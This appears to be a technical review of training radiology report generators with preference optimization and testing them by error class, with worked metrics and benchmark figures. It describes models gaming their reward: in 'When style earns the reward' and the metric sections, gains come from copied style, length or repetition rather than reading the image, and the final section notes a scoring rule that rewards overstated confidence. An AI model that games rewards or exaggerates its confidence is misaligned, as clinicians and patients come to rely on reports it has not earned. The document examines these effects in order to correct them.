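Language models don't always make the edit the developer asked for. A clinician who reviewed 100 of ReXErr's altered reports found 17 with errors that neither a person nor an AI model would plausibly make. Clinicians who reviewed 400 pairs from *Beyond Scalar Scores* flagged 28. Some of these pairs had an error that was more or less serious than labeled, some had an edit that changed nothing important, and others differed only in style.

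Clear instructions can prevent some of these failures. The prompt in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* allows one error per sentence and forbids changes that keep the meaning, such as replacing "normal" with "unremarkable". Any finding the model adds has to suit the body part and the type of scan. Simple scripts can catch empty or unchanged reports and count the edits.

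Checking that the edit belongs to the intended class is harder to automate. Sun and colleagues' reviewers could check this by reading the reports, because all four of their error types are visible in the text. For satisfaction of search, a reviewer also has to know what else the radiograph shows, and for satisfaction of report, they have to see the old report that the model received.

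## Does training against deliberately wrong reports reduce the errors?

A developer can pair each wrong report with a good report on the same scan and train a model to prefer the good one. Experiments show that this reduces some kinds of error, such as mentions of earlier scans that never happened. Nobody seems to have tested whether it works better when the errors are chosen from radiologists' classifications.

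### How DPO works

Most of these experiments use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Earlier methods trained a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then trained the main model to earn high rewards from it. DPO needs no reward model. The developer makes two copies of a model, freezes one and trains the other. Each answer has a score:

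s(answer) = log (its probability in the trained copy / its probability in the frozen copy)

The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely. For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [s(good) − s(bad)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and β is a constant, often 0.1.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives this from the earlier methods, which maximize a reward r while penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point. The best model then gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and divided by a constant Z, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives β × s(answer) + β × log Z. The term β × log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

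Suppose the pair for the invented patient is:

> Good: A 1 cm nodule is present in the left upper lobe.
>
> Bad: A 1 cm nodule is present in the right upper lobe.

A model writes one word at a time, so the log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its words. The words before "left" and "right" are identical, so they cancel out. Suppose the frozen copy gives each side a probability of 0.5, and training changes these to 0.8 for "left" and 0.2 for "right". Ignoring the last two words, the scores now differ by log(0.8/0.5) − log(0.2/0.5) = 1.39, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

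### When style earns the reward

In that pair, the model can reduce the loss only by getting the side correct. Most pairs differ in more than one way. Developers often use the radiologist's report as the good answer and the model's own report as the bad one, and these differ in length and phrasing as well as medical content.

Suppose 20 words in the radiologist's report differ from the model's only in style. If training makes each of them 10% more likely, the report's score rises by 20 × log 1.1 = 1.91. That is more than the model gained by learning the side, and the model can make this gain without using the radiograph.

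In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with reference answers as the good ones became better at ranking good answers above bad ones and copied the references' length, but its medical accuracy did not improve. They also tried matching the style of the two answers in each pair. On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, accuracy was 56.6% with mismatched styles, 62.1% when both answers were in the references' style and 63.6% when both were in the model's. On another set, VQA-RAD, the references' style did best.

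The way developers choose the good answer can also reward style. When they used the automatic GREEN score to choose, DPO raised one model's GREEN score by 30.6% on MIMIC-CXR, but *CheXalign* reports a gain of 20.5% after correcting for report length. On a second collection, the correction reduced the gain from 29.9% to 9.7%. According to *RadMatch*, the added length was mostly repetition, and repeating a report raises its GREEN score by 0.08.

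### Rewarding only the words that matter

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues designed FIRE-MPO to keep the reward on the medical content. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question about a scan, or writes a report. If the answer is wrong, another AI model corrects only the wrong words. If it is right, the other model changes a few words to make it wrong. Either way, both answers keep the original style.
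2. An AI model marks the words that differ, and only those words count towards the scores.
3. Software finds the part of the image that the question is about and covers it with noise. With this altered image, training reverses the preference, so the model loses reward for giving the right answer without the evidence for it.
4. An extra term penalizes the trained copy for moving too far from the frozen one.

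The full loss is

loss = −log σ(D) − 0.1 × log σ(−D′) + 0.01 × K

D is β × [s(good) − s(bad)] for the marked words with the original image, D′ is the same quantity with the altered image, and K is the penalty for drifting.

The reversed preference makes more sense for some errors than for others. If noise hides the invented patient's nodule, a report that omits it is a fair description of the altered image. But if the nodule is in the left lung, hiding it does not make a report that places it in the right lung any more accurate. The model might even learn to name whichever lung has no noise.

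#### The main results

The researchers tested FIRE-MPO on HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, and Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose one. Each figure below is the average of the accuracy on SLAKE and VQA-RAD and the GREEN score on IU-Xray, a collection of chest radiographs and reports. MMedPO is an earlier method that gives some pairs more weight than others.

| Model | Before training | DPO | MMedPO | Best other method | FIRE-MPO |
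| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 61.2 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 63.2 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 66.1 | 67.4 |

Ordinary DPO made the second model slightly worse. The next-best method after FIRE-MPO was different for each model, but both methods, like FIRE-MPO, reward only part of the answer. FIRE-MPO leads them by less than two points, so much of its advantage over DPO may come from that shared feature.

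The altered images contributed little. Without them, the medical model still averaged 69.3, and its reports scored slightly higher. The penalty for drifting from the frozen copy mattered far more, and removing it lowered the GREEN score from 80.7 to 58.4. The penalty has two parts. One preserves the range of answers the frozen copy would give, and the other discourages answers to which the frozen copy assigns a low probability. The paper's text attributes the drop to removing the first part, but its table shows a large drop only when both parts were removed. With either part alone, the score stayed at about 79 or above.

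#### Where the reward went

To find out which words each method rewarded, the researchers had models trained with DPO, MMedPO and FIRE-MPO score the same correct reports. For each report, they recorded which model gave the medical words the highest total score. This was FIRE-MPO on 59% of reports, MMedPO on 27% and DPO on 14%, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other words, the three were much closer, at 30%, 33% and 36%.

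The 59% is a win rate, not the share of FIRE-MPO's reward that went to medical words. It is partly a check that the training worked as intended, since FIRE-MPO rewards only the words that differ within each pair, and those are mostly medical terms. "Medical words" here includes every finding, location and measurement in the report, whether or not the diagnosis depends on it.

#### The pairs or the training method?

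FIRE-MPO changes both the pairs and the loss. To separate their effects, the researchers trained the medical model with every combination of three kinds of pair and three losses. The table gives the accuracy of each version on SLAKE.

| Pairs | DPO loss | MMedPO loss | FIRE-MPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both answers in the references' style | 62.0% | 63.0% | 63.8% |
| MMedPO's pairs | 63.4% | 65.8% | 66.5% |
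| Small edits to the model's own answers | 64.3% | 66.3% | 68.1% |

Better pairs alone add 2.3 points to the top-left figure, so a developer who can't change the loss can still benefit from them. The new loss alone adds 1.8 points, and the two together add 6.1, more than the sum of the separate gains. All nine figures come from one model and one set of questions, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

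### Training against a single class

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a model to avoid one error, inventing earlier scans. They took 19,806 real reports that probably mentioned an earlier scan and had GPT-4 remove those mentions. They then trained the model to prefer the edited reports to the originals. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the mentions, so the preferred reports still contained many.

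They tried ordinary DPO and two versions that gave less weight to the lines GPT-4 had left unchanged. They also tried plain fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the edited reports and uses no bad ones. They used a list of keywords to count mentions of earlier scans, and had a radiologist or trainee check reports on 33 patients for major errors.

| Training | Lines mentioning an earlier scan, per report | Reports with a major error |
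| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.34 | 64% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.28 | 61% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.42 | 64% |
| DPO, unchanged lines at half weight | 0.28 | 85% |
| DPO, unchanged lines ignored | 0.39 | 70% |

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on good and bad versions of reports together, reduced the number of lines mentioning invented scans by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. When human readers counted these lines for 33 patients, they found a smaller reduction, by a factor of 1.9 to 3.2. Plain fine-tuning, which uses only good reports, hardly changed the number of invented scans, although it gave the best scores for overall accuracy.

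The version that removed the most invented scans also had the most major errors. The rise in major errors, from 64% to 85% of reports, is only seven more reports out of 33, so it could be chance. But anyone who counted only invented scans would have picked this version as best.

A model trained to stop inventing earlier scans may still miss nodules. It never received an earlier scan, so it could learn to avoid all comparisons without getting better at reading radiographs. It has to use the image to find nodules and name the correct side.

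Kobayashi and colleagues trained against omissions. Ordinary DPO works poorly for this because it treats findings that a report does not mention as absent, and the original reports left out 44% of the enlarged hearts that at least one radiologist saw.

The training method corrects for findings missing from reports by using an estimate of how many patients really have the finding. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have fluid around the lung and the reports mention it in 16 of them. Ordinary DPO would use the other 84 patients as examples where leaving out the fluid is right, though four of them have it. The correction calculates the total loss for preferring omission over all 100 patients, then subtracts 20 times the average loss among the 16 known cases. The result is an estimate of the total loss for the 80 patients without fluid.

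Kobayashi and colleagues tested the correction by deleting findings from 10–30% of reports known to be positive. As they deleted more, models trained with ordinary DPO reported fewer of the real findings. Models trained with the correction still reported 76–77% of them at the 30% deletion rate, without a comparable rise in overcalls.

The results on real omissions were less clear. The correction assumes that omitted cases look like reported ones. For enlarged hearts they did not, and the correction was no better than ordinary DPO at recovering omitted cases. Some models also began to overcall more. Overestimating how common a finding is can cause this by pushing the model to report it too often.

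### Giving some mistakes more weight

DPO normally gives naming the wrong side of the body the same weight as a trivial wording error. *MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the loss for each preference pair by a weight for its clinical relevance. For wrong answers, several medical language models take turns proposing a relevance score until their scores agree or they run out of rounds. For images with noise added over the diseased area, the weight depends on the software's confidence score for locating that area.

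These weights don't measure severity, because a plausible but harmless mistake could get a high weight. Zhu and colleagues' example of an error with little clinical relevance is a gallstone in the lung, which a model can reject easily because it is so implausible. The language models also score the answers without seeing the image.

Adding the weights raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.0 points on the two question sets. On IU-Xray reports, the average score rose from 10.95 to 15.66 for pairs with wrong answers, and from 19.30 to 25.00 for pairs with altered images. On MIMIC-CXR, it rose by less than 0.1 in both cases. Zhu and colleagues scored reports by how closely their wording matched a reference, so even the large gains do not show that the model made fewer medical errors.

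Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, use a method called DPO-Clin, which does not weight the pairs. Software compares the model's report with the reference and lists extra findings, missing findings, and findings wrongly described as present or absent. GPT-4o uses the list to correct the model's report while keeping its wording. The method then looks for another patient's image that matches the uncorrected report, and reverses the preference so that the uncorrected report is preferred for that image.

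This method suits laterality errors better than noise does. If the model reported the invented patient's left-lung nodule as being on the right, the method would look for a patient with a nodule in the right lung, for whom "right" is the correct answer.

On MIMIC-CXR, DPO-Clin raised one model's F1 from 0.627 to 0.654, compared with 0.639 for MMedPO. In a test of the corrected reports alone, F1 was 0.645 when GPT-4o had the list of errors and 0.615 when it did not, which is worse than no extra training. When Hu and colleagues used the original references as the good reports, the model's wording matched the references slightly better, but its clinical scores fell. They sort errors into three classes to build the pairs but report only overall scores, so it is not clear which errors became rarer.

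A developer can also train a model to make fewer errors without preparing wrong reports. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) describes training in which an AI judge counts the clinical errors in each report the model writes, and fewer errors earn a higher reward. Errors fell steadily with this reward but levelled off without it.

### Do chosen classes work better than generic mistakes?

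FIRE-MPO's wrong answers come from prompting an AI model, not from a radiologists' error classification. For questions, the prompt requests a "medically plausible alternative" to a correct answer. For reports, it allows changes to two or three words per sentence and requires the format to stay the same. Those rules make it easy to swap left and right but hard to delete the mention of a nodule, so under-reading is probably rare among the pairs of correct and wrong reports.

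Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues do not report results by error class either. The closest figures they give are *precision*, which falls when reports contain false findings, and *recall*, which falls when reports omit real ones. On IU-Xray, FIRE-MPO raised the medical model's precision from 76.4 to 82.5 and its recall from 58.5 to 63.6. FIRE-MPO had the best average, but MMedPO was better at avoiding omissions, with a recall of 68.5.

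Zou and colleagues trained a model on labelled classes of error to find and correct mistakes in existing reports. They report improvements of 38.3% in detection and 5.2% in correction, but a model that can detect when a finished report names the wrong side may still make that mistake when it writes a report itself.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closest to running the missing test in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*. They first tested nine versions of DPO with generic mistakes and found that plain fine-tuning improved question answering about as much as DPO did. Two experts then reviewed a sample of the models' descriptions and reports and sorted the common mistakes into four classes. The researchers built 10,000 new pairs around these classes, using GPT-4o to change only the relevant words.

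The fairest comparison is to a model trained with the same loss on the same number of generic mistakes, also written by GPT-4o. The table gives accuracy on questions related to each class.

| Class | Questions | Before training | Generic mistakes | Chosen classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong type of image, such as CT for MRI | 557 | 49.8% | 63.6% | 69.4% |
| Wrong side or position | 522 | 26.6% | 30.4% | 35.9% |
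| Wrong body part | 6,233 | 40.3% | 42.2% | 45.5% |
| Location too vague | 813 | 10.0% | 13.2% | 20.8% |

The chosen classes did better in every row, which is good evidence that the choice of mistakes matters even when their number stays the same. But the researchers used the same keywords to choose the training pairs and to sort the test questions, which may favour the chosen classes. A question containing the word "left" counts towards the second row even if the model gets it wrong for some other reason.

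The four classes also come from the models' own mistakes, not from research on radiologists. None covers omissions, and the researchers did not test the targeted training on report writing, though their earlier review of reports suggests that they should have. After training on generic pairs, severe misreadings fell from 82.5% to 57.5% of reports, while minor ones rose from 15% to 35%. Reports that gave too vague a location rose from nine to 22 out of 40. Kim and colleagues conclude that DPO turned severe errors into minor ones without solving the underlying problem.

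### A comparison that would settle it

A direct test would start with four copies of one report-writing model and train them differently:

| Copy | Training |
| --- | --- |
| A | None |
| B | Plain fine-tuning on the good reports |
| C | DPO with 10,000 generic mistakes |
| D | DPO with 2,000 mistakes from each of five radiologists' classes |

The five error classes could be under-reading, satisfaction of search, satisfaction of report, laterality errors and faulty reasoning. Copies B, C and D should train on the same patients and the same good reports. If D receives old reports for the satisfaction-of-report pairs, B and C should receive them too. C and D should also use the same loss and have mistakes of similar length. Otherwise, one could do better for reasons unrelated to the error classes.

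Including equal numbers of each error class will take some planning, because not every report can contain every mistake. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, only 56% of conclusions mentioned a side that the researchers could swap, and 52% contained a word for severity. The researchers compensated by using the rarer errors more often in training. Repeating the same few reports could make a model memorize them, so it would be better to include more patients whose reports can contain the rarer errors.

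Once the copies were trained, radiologists who don't know which copy wrote each report would check new reports against the scans and count the errors in each class. To measure satisfaction of search, they would compare how often each copy misses a nodule with and without another abnormality on the image. They would also count overcalls on normal scans and major errors of any kind, because the version of Banerjee and colleagues' model that best removed mentions of invented scans may have made more major errors.

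If D does better than C, the developer still won't know whether the radiologists' classes helped or D just had better-made mistakes. Training five more copies, each against one class, would help separate these explanations. If the classes matter, the copy trained against laterality errors should improve most on laterality, and the copy trained against under-reading should improve most on omissions. If all five improve equally on everything, the choice of class makes little difference.

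The test would have to be large. Suppose C misses 20% of nodules and D misses 15%. If they read different patients' scans, each would need about 900 nodules for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. If C names the wrong side for 1% of findings and D for 0.5%, each would need about 4,700 findings. Having both copies read the same scans should reduce these numbers.

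## How should a safety test cover each class of error?

A model that reads scans fairly well on average can still miss every case of one dangerous disease. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) gave five downloadable models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. The questions covered seven findings, each present in 432 radiographs and absent in 432 others, so a model that always gave the same answer would be right half the time.

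| Model | Right answers overall | Pneumothoraces found | Nodules found | Atelectasis found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 38% | 43% | 95% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 67% | 54% | 63% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

(The fifth model answered "no" to almost everything.)

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed every pneumothorax (air around the lung), which can kill within hours. MedGemma had the best average but found only 38% of pneumothoraces, so a hospital that chose by the average would have passed over Lingshu, which found 67%. MedGemma's 95% detection rate for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) is also misleading, because the model reported atelectasis on 68% of the radiographs that did not show it.

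Kale and Bajwa tried four ways of wording the question, and the two models still detected at most a few cases of pneumothorax. On a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, the models again missed all 432, including the 144 largest. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times the size found 19 of the 432 in the first collection.

The averages of these two models gave some warning, since both were barely above chance. The same failure would be much harder to see in a stronger model's average. If the model answered 95% of questions correctly for six findings and "no" to every question about pneumothorax, its average would still be 89%. The failure would be even harder to notice on ordinary scans. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, a model that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time.

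### Choosing classes and finding cases

A safety test should report misses and false alarms separately for each class of error. A developer can start with the classes that could do the most harm, and should include some that radiologists' lists lack, such as references to earlier scans that don't exist.

Dangerous classes of error are often rare, so the developer has to look for cases instead of taking scans as they come. If one scan in 500 gives the AI a chance to make a particular error, 10,000 unselected scans contain about 20 cases, and collecting 300 cases would take 150,000 scans.

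Searching old reports for the word "nodule" is quicker, but it finds only nodules that a radiologist reported. Missed nodules, which the test may need most, have to come from later CTs or from patients who turned out to have cancer. If the test includes pneumothorax patients who have already been treated, a model could score well by recognizing the chest drain. When Kale and Bajwa checked 150 of their pneumothorax radiographs, MedGemma reported a drain on 54%. The cases should also vary in difficulty, because detection can depend on it. On the second collection, MedGemma found 40% of the smallest pneumothoraces and 55% of the largest.

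A test with extra rare cases doesn't reflect how often those cases occur in normal work. Suppose a model finds 80% of pneumothoraces and raises a false alarm on 10% of scans without one. In a test where half the scans show a pneumothorax, eight of every nine alarms are correct. In 10,000 ordinary scans with 20 cases, the model raises 16 correct alarms and 998 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. The model's two error rates are the same in both settings, so the developer should report those rates and then use them to calculate what share of alarms would be correct at the hospital's own prevalence.

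### Including normal scans

A test of only abnormal scans rewards a model for reporting as much as possible. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes two mock examinations that show this effect. Harrison.ai, the researchers' company, modelled both on an examination for British radiologists.

The older format has 30 radiographs per sheet, about half of them normal. Each correct answer earns two points and the pass mark is 54 out of 60, so a candidate needs 27 correct answers. The format that replaced it in 2025 has 25 radiographs, all abnormal, and each answer earns up to five points.

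| System | Half-normal sheets passed, of 70 | All-abnormal sheets passed, of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harrison.Rad 1 | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 24.3% | 50.0% |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | 15.7% | 62.5% |

Harrison.Rad 1.5+ is the 1.5 model inside a larger system that can consult other models. It did best when every scan was abnormal, but did worse than 1.5 alone when half were normal. Mall and colleagues attribute this to its more detailed answers, which lose points on normal scans.

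The lead of 1.5+ on the abnormal sheets is only two sheets out of 16, which could easily be chance. Better evidence comes from 1,053 separate questions about whether a scan was normal, where 1.5+ scored 78.3% and 1.5 scored 82.8%. The two columns of the table also can't be compared, because the formats differ in scoring, pass marks and share of normal scans.

On a test with 15 abnormal and 15 normal scans, a model that identifies every abnormality but overcalls four of the normal scans gets 26 answers right, scores 52 and fails. If all the scans were abnormal, its tendency to overcall normal scans would not lower its score.

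GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 passed no sheets in either format. Mall and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and limited Claude to 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, so these results are weak evidence of what general-purpose models can do.

Some of the normal scans in a safety test should contain harmless things that look like disease, such as a nipple shadow that resembles a nodule. Otherwise the false-alarm rate will be lower in the test than it would be in a clinic.

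### Changing one condition at a time

To find out whether pneumonia, a narrow question or an old report contributes to missed nodules, the developer can give the model two versions of the same case that differ in one condition. These are possible pairs for the invented patient:

| Class | Version 1 | Version 2 | Sign of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under-reading | Radiograph as taken | Nodule erased | The model reports no nodule in either version |
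| Satisfaction of search | Pneumonia erased | Radiograph as taken | It reports the nodule only in version 1 |
| Inattentional blindness | "Report everything abnormal" | "Does this patient have pneumonia?" | It reports the nodule only in version 1 |
| Satisfaction of report | Corrected old report, which mentions the nodule | Original old report, which calls the lungs clear | It reports the nodule only in version 1 |
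| Laterality error | Radiograph as taken | Similar patient with a nodule in the right lung | It names the same side for both |
| Faulty reasoning | Last year's film as taken | Last year's film with the nodule erased | It calls the nodule long-standing in both |
| Invented earlier scan | Last year's film supplied | No earlier film supplied | It makes a comparison in both |

Most of these pairs need an extra check, because an edit can change the model's answer by itself. The developer can make a harmless edit of similar size to the other version, or measure how often harmless edits change the answer. Kale and Bajwa took the second approach. Like Lotfinia and colleagues, they swapped in radiographs for which the correct answer was the opposite, but they also made small changes to the originals, such as rotating them by two degrees. Their measure was

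share of answers changed by the swap − share changed by the small edits

It was 0.46 for Lingshu and 0.09 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, where 1 would be ideal.

To test for satisfaction of search, the developer should also erase the nodule from both versions, making four in all. As in the experiments on radiologists, counting false positives on the versions without a nodule helps to show whether pneumonia makes the model worse at detecting nodules or only raises its threshold for reporting them.

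When the old report has been corrected to mention the nodule, a model could copy that finding without using the radiograph. A third version with no old report shows what the model finds from the radiograph alone. The test should also include patients whose old report describes a nodule that the new radiograph does not show.

The developer has to decide in advance what counts as a failure on the narrow question, because Shin's inattentional gap does not define this. A developer might excuse a model for leaving out an old fracture when asked about pneumonia, but not for leaving out a pneumothorax.

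### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a test contains 20 cases of one class and the model gets them all right. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − r)^20. This is 5% when r is 14%, so a perfect score on 20 cases is still compatible with failing one case in seven. For n cases without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the solution of

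(1 − r)^n = 0.05

which is roughly 3 / n.

| Cases, all handled correctly | Failure rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

These limits hold only if the cases are independent and resemble those the model will be used on. Ten edited copies of one radiograph don't count as ten cases, and 300 scans from one hospital can't rule out failures on another hospital's machines.

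Common errors need fewer cases, but 20 is too few even for those. If a model misses 20% of 300 nodules, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. If it misses 20% of only 20 nodules, the margin is about 18 points, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 38%.

Testing many classes also creates more chances for a lucky result. Suppose a model fails 1% of cases in each of 12 classes, and each class is tested with 300 independent cases. The model has a 5% chance of passing every case in any given class, and a 46% chance of doing so in at least one class. A developer who advertises only the best class could therefore mislead people with accurate figures.

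### Comparing the two versions

Suppose the developer has 300 patients with a nodule and pneumonia, and gives the model each radiograph with and without the pneumonia. The results might be:

| | Nodule reported with pneumonia present | Nodule missed with pneumonia present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nodule reported with pneumonia erased | 210 | 36 |
| Nodule missed with pneumonia erased | 12 | 42 |

The model misses 78 nodules (26%) when the pneumonia is present and 54 (18%) when it is not. The difference of eight percentage points comes from the 48 patients whose result changes. In 36 of them, the model misses the nodule only when the pneumonia is present, and in the other 12, only when it is absent.

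If the pneumonia made no difference, each of those 48 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Forty-eight tosses split 36 to 12 or more unevenly less than once in 1,000 attempts, so chance is a poor explanation. The same two miss rates would have been weaker evidence if the developer had instead compared 300 patients who had pneumonia with 300 others who did not. The two groups' nodules could then differ in how hard they were to see, which pairing prevents, so a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

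Many models give different answers when given the same input twice, which can also make a result change between versions. Kale and Bajwa chose settings that make a model repeat its answer exactly. A developer who wants to test the settings patients will encounter can instead run each version several times and compare the average for each patient.

### Turning errors into a score

Radiologists can't read every report that a model writes during development, so developers often have another language model do the counting. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a small language model to compare a generated report with a radiologist's reference report. It counts findings that match and errors in the six categories from Yu and colleagues, and it separates clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. The score is

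GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

or 0 if nothing matches.

A report that describes the hypothetical patient's pneumonia but omits the nodule has one match and one error, so it scores 0.5. A report that describes both findings and invents two more also scores 0.5, although its errors belong to a different class. If the first report adds four correct statements about normal anatomy and the judge counts them as matches, its score rises to 5 / (5 + 1) = 0.83, even though it still omits the nodule.

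Ostmeier and colleagues compared GREEN with the radiologists' error counts in ReXVal using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The GREEN score had a tau of 0.63. The total number of errors found by the GREEN model had a tau of 0.79, close to the 0.81 between the radiologists themselves, so the score's formula loses some of the useful information in the counts. The score was slightly better than the total at predicting which of two reports radiologists would prefer (62% compared with 57%), but this comparison used no more than 100 pairs, which is too few to show which measure predicts preferences better.

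#### Metrics that weight severity

GREEN gives a missed pneumothorax and a missed nodule the same penalty if the judge classifies both as significant. CRIMSON uses four severity weights, so it penalizes them differently. It also ignores normal findings, so extra sentences about healthy anatomy can't raise the score.

The evidence that CRIMSON is better than GREEN depends on the test. Baharoon and colleagues compared both with radiologists' counts of significant errors and found nearly equal correlations, with a Kendall's tau of 0.61–0.71 for CRIMSON and 0.62–0.70 for GREEN. In a separate set of 30 cases, CRIMSON ranked the reports correctly in all 30 and GREEN in 10, but Baharoon and colleagues had written those cases to test the principles on which they built CRIMSON.

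*Beyond Scalar Scores* provides a more independent comparison, using 200 pairs of reports with a clinically significant difference and 200 with only harmless differences. CRIMSON classified 75% of the significant pairs and 80.5% of the harmless ones correctly, compared with 53.5% and 41.5% for GREEN.

*RadMatch*, a later metric, splits both reports into single findings, matches them, and gives each a level of urgency that can depend on why the patient had the scan. If a doctor ordered a CT to look for a blood clot in the lungs, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error. The main score is the number of errors above the lowest level of urgency. On CT reports, its agreement with radiologists' counts of significant errors was 0.45, compared with 0.35 for CRIMSON and 0.40 between two radiologists. Exceeding the radiologists' agreement with each other is less impressive because that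 agreement was so low.

*RadRef* (2026) describes a metric that needs no reference report. It uses AI models to estimate which findings the radiograph shows, and weights each finding by the square of its relevance to the reason for the scan, so a finding with relevance 0.5 counts a quarter as much as one with relevance 1. Doing without a reference report avoids copying a radiologist's omissions, such as the nodule missing from last year's report on the invented patient. But if the models overlook the nodule too, a report that omits it will lose few or no points.

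#### One score cannot stand in for a class

*RadMatch* also measured how well scores for whole CT reports tracked radiologists' counts of particular errors.

| | Invented findings | Missed findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| RadMatch | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| CRIMSON | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| GREEN | 0.16 | −0.03 |

The two radiologists largely agreed about omissions, but none of the three scores predicted them well. Omissions were rare in these reports, so the scores mostly reflected other errors. A safety test has the same problem whenever a dangerous class of error is rare, and counting that class separately solves it. RadMatch and GREEN can both provide such counts, but this comparison did not use them.

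Separate counts can also reveal unexpected gaps. *RadMatch* examined which details models got right on abdominal CT and found that NV-Reason-CT stated a size for only 13 of the 1,852 measured findings it matched.

### Can a model judge name the class?

Automated judges are less reliable at sorting errors into categories than at counting them. Ostmeier and colleagues measured the GREEN model's accuracy in each category against the average radiologist. Its accuracy was 34% for false findings, 38% for omissions, 60% for location, 54% for severity, 65% for invented comparisons and 68% for omitted comparisons.

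The accuracy figures for the last four categories probably overstate how well the judges count errors, because a judge that always counts zero is usually right when an error is rare. GPT-4 and a small model without extra training on radiology texts had identical accuracy in all four categories, which is unlikely unless both were mostly counting zero.

The instructions given to an LLM judge may exclude errors it is supposed to count. The GREEN prompt reproduced in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* lists false and missing findings among the errors to count, but also includes the instruction "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports." Taken literally, that rules out both categories, because an invented or omitted finding appears in only one report.

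Model judges also tend to be too strict. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, GPT-5.1 recognized 98.5% of the significant differences but only 42.5% of the harmless ones. Having it find the differences first and judge their importance in a second step raised its score on harmless differences to 69.5%. The same change lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on them from 84% to 51%, so a developer can't assume a prompt that improves one judge will improve another.

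*RadMatch* had a more favourable result. Three radiologists reviewed 1,091 of its decisions on 60 pairs of reports and confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but only 75 of the 100 it had classified as significant. The radiologists could see each decision before making their own, and radiologists tend to follow suggestions, so the true agreement may be lower.

Paired cases make the judge's job much easier. The developer already knows that the invented patient has a nodule in the left lung, so the judge only has to answer a question such as "Does this report mention a nodule in the left lung?" instead of finding and classifying every difference between two reports. For laterality, a simple program can compare the sides, as RadMatch does. Radiologists should still check a sample from every class, without seeing the judge's answers first.

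### Letting the model decline to answer

A missed pneumothorax is more dangerous when the model reports high confidence, because a doctor has less reason to check. RadLE 2.0, the successor to Datta and colleagues' test of difficult cases, takes the model's confidence into account when scoring its answers. It has 200 cases, and its developers tested 16 models. Each model rates its confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know".

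According to The Decoder, a correct answer given with high confidence earns ten points, an equally confident wrong answer loses ten, and "I don't know" scores zero. Out of a maximum of 2,000 points, radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap in raw accuracy was much smaller, with Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, coming close to the radiologists.

Suppose a model can correctly answer 80 of the 200 cases. If it answers those with full confidence and declines the rest, it scores 800. If it also answers the other 120 wrongly with full confidence, it scores −400, although its accuracy is 40% either way. According to The Decoder, several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more often.

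The rule can reward a model for overstating its confidence. If points rise and fall in proportion to the confidence rating, a model that is 60% sure maximizes its expected score by reporting full confidence, because it gains points more often than it loses them. Training on such a score might teach a model to exaggerate.

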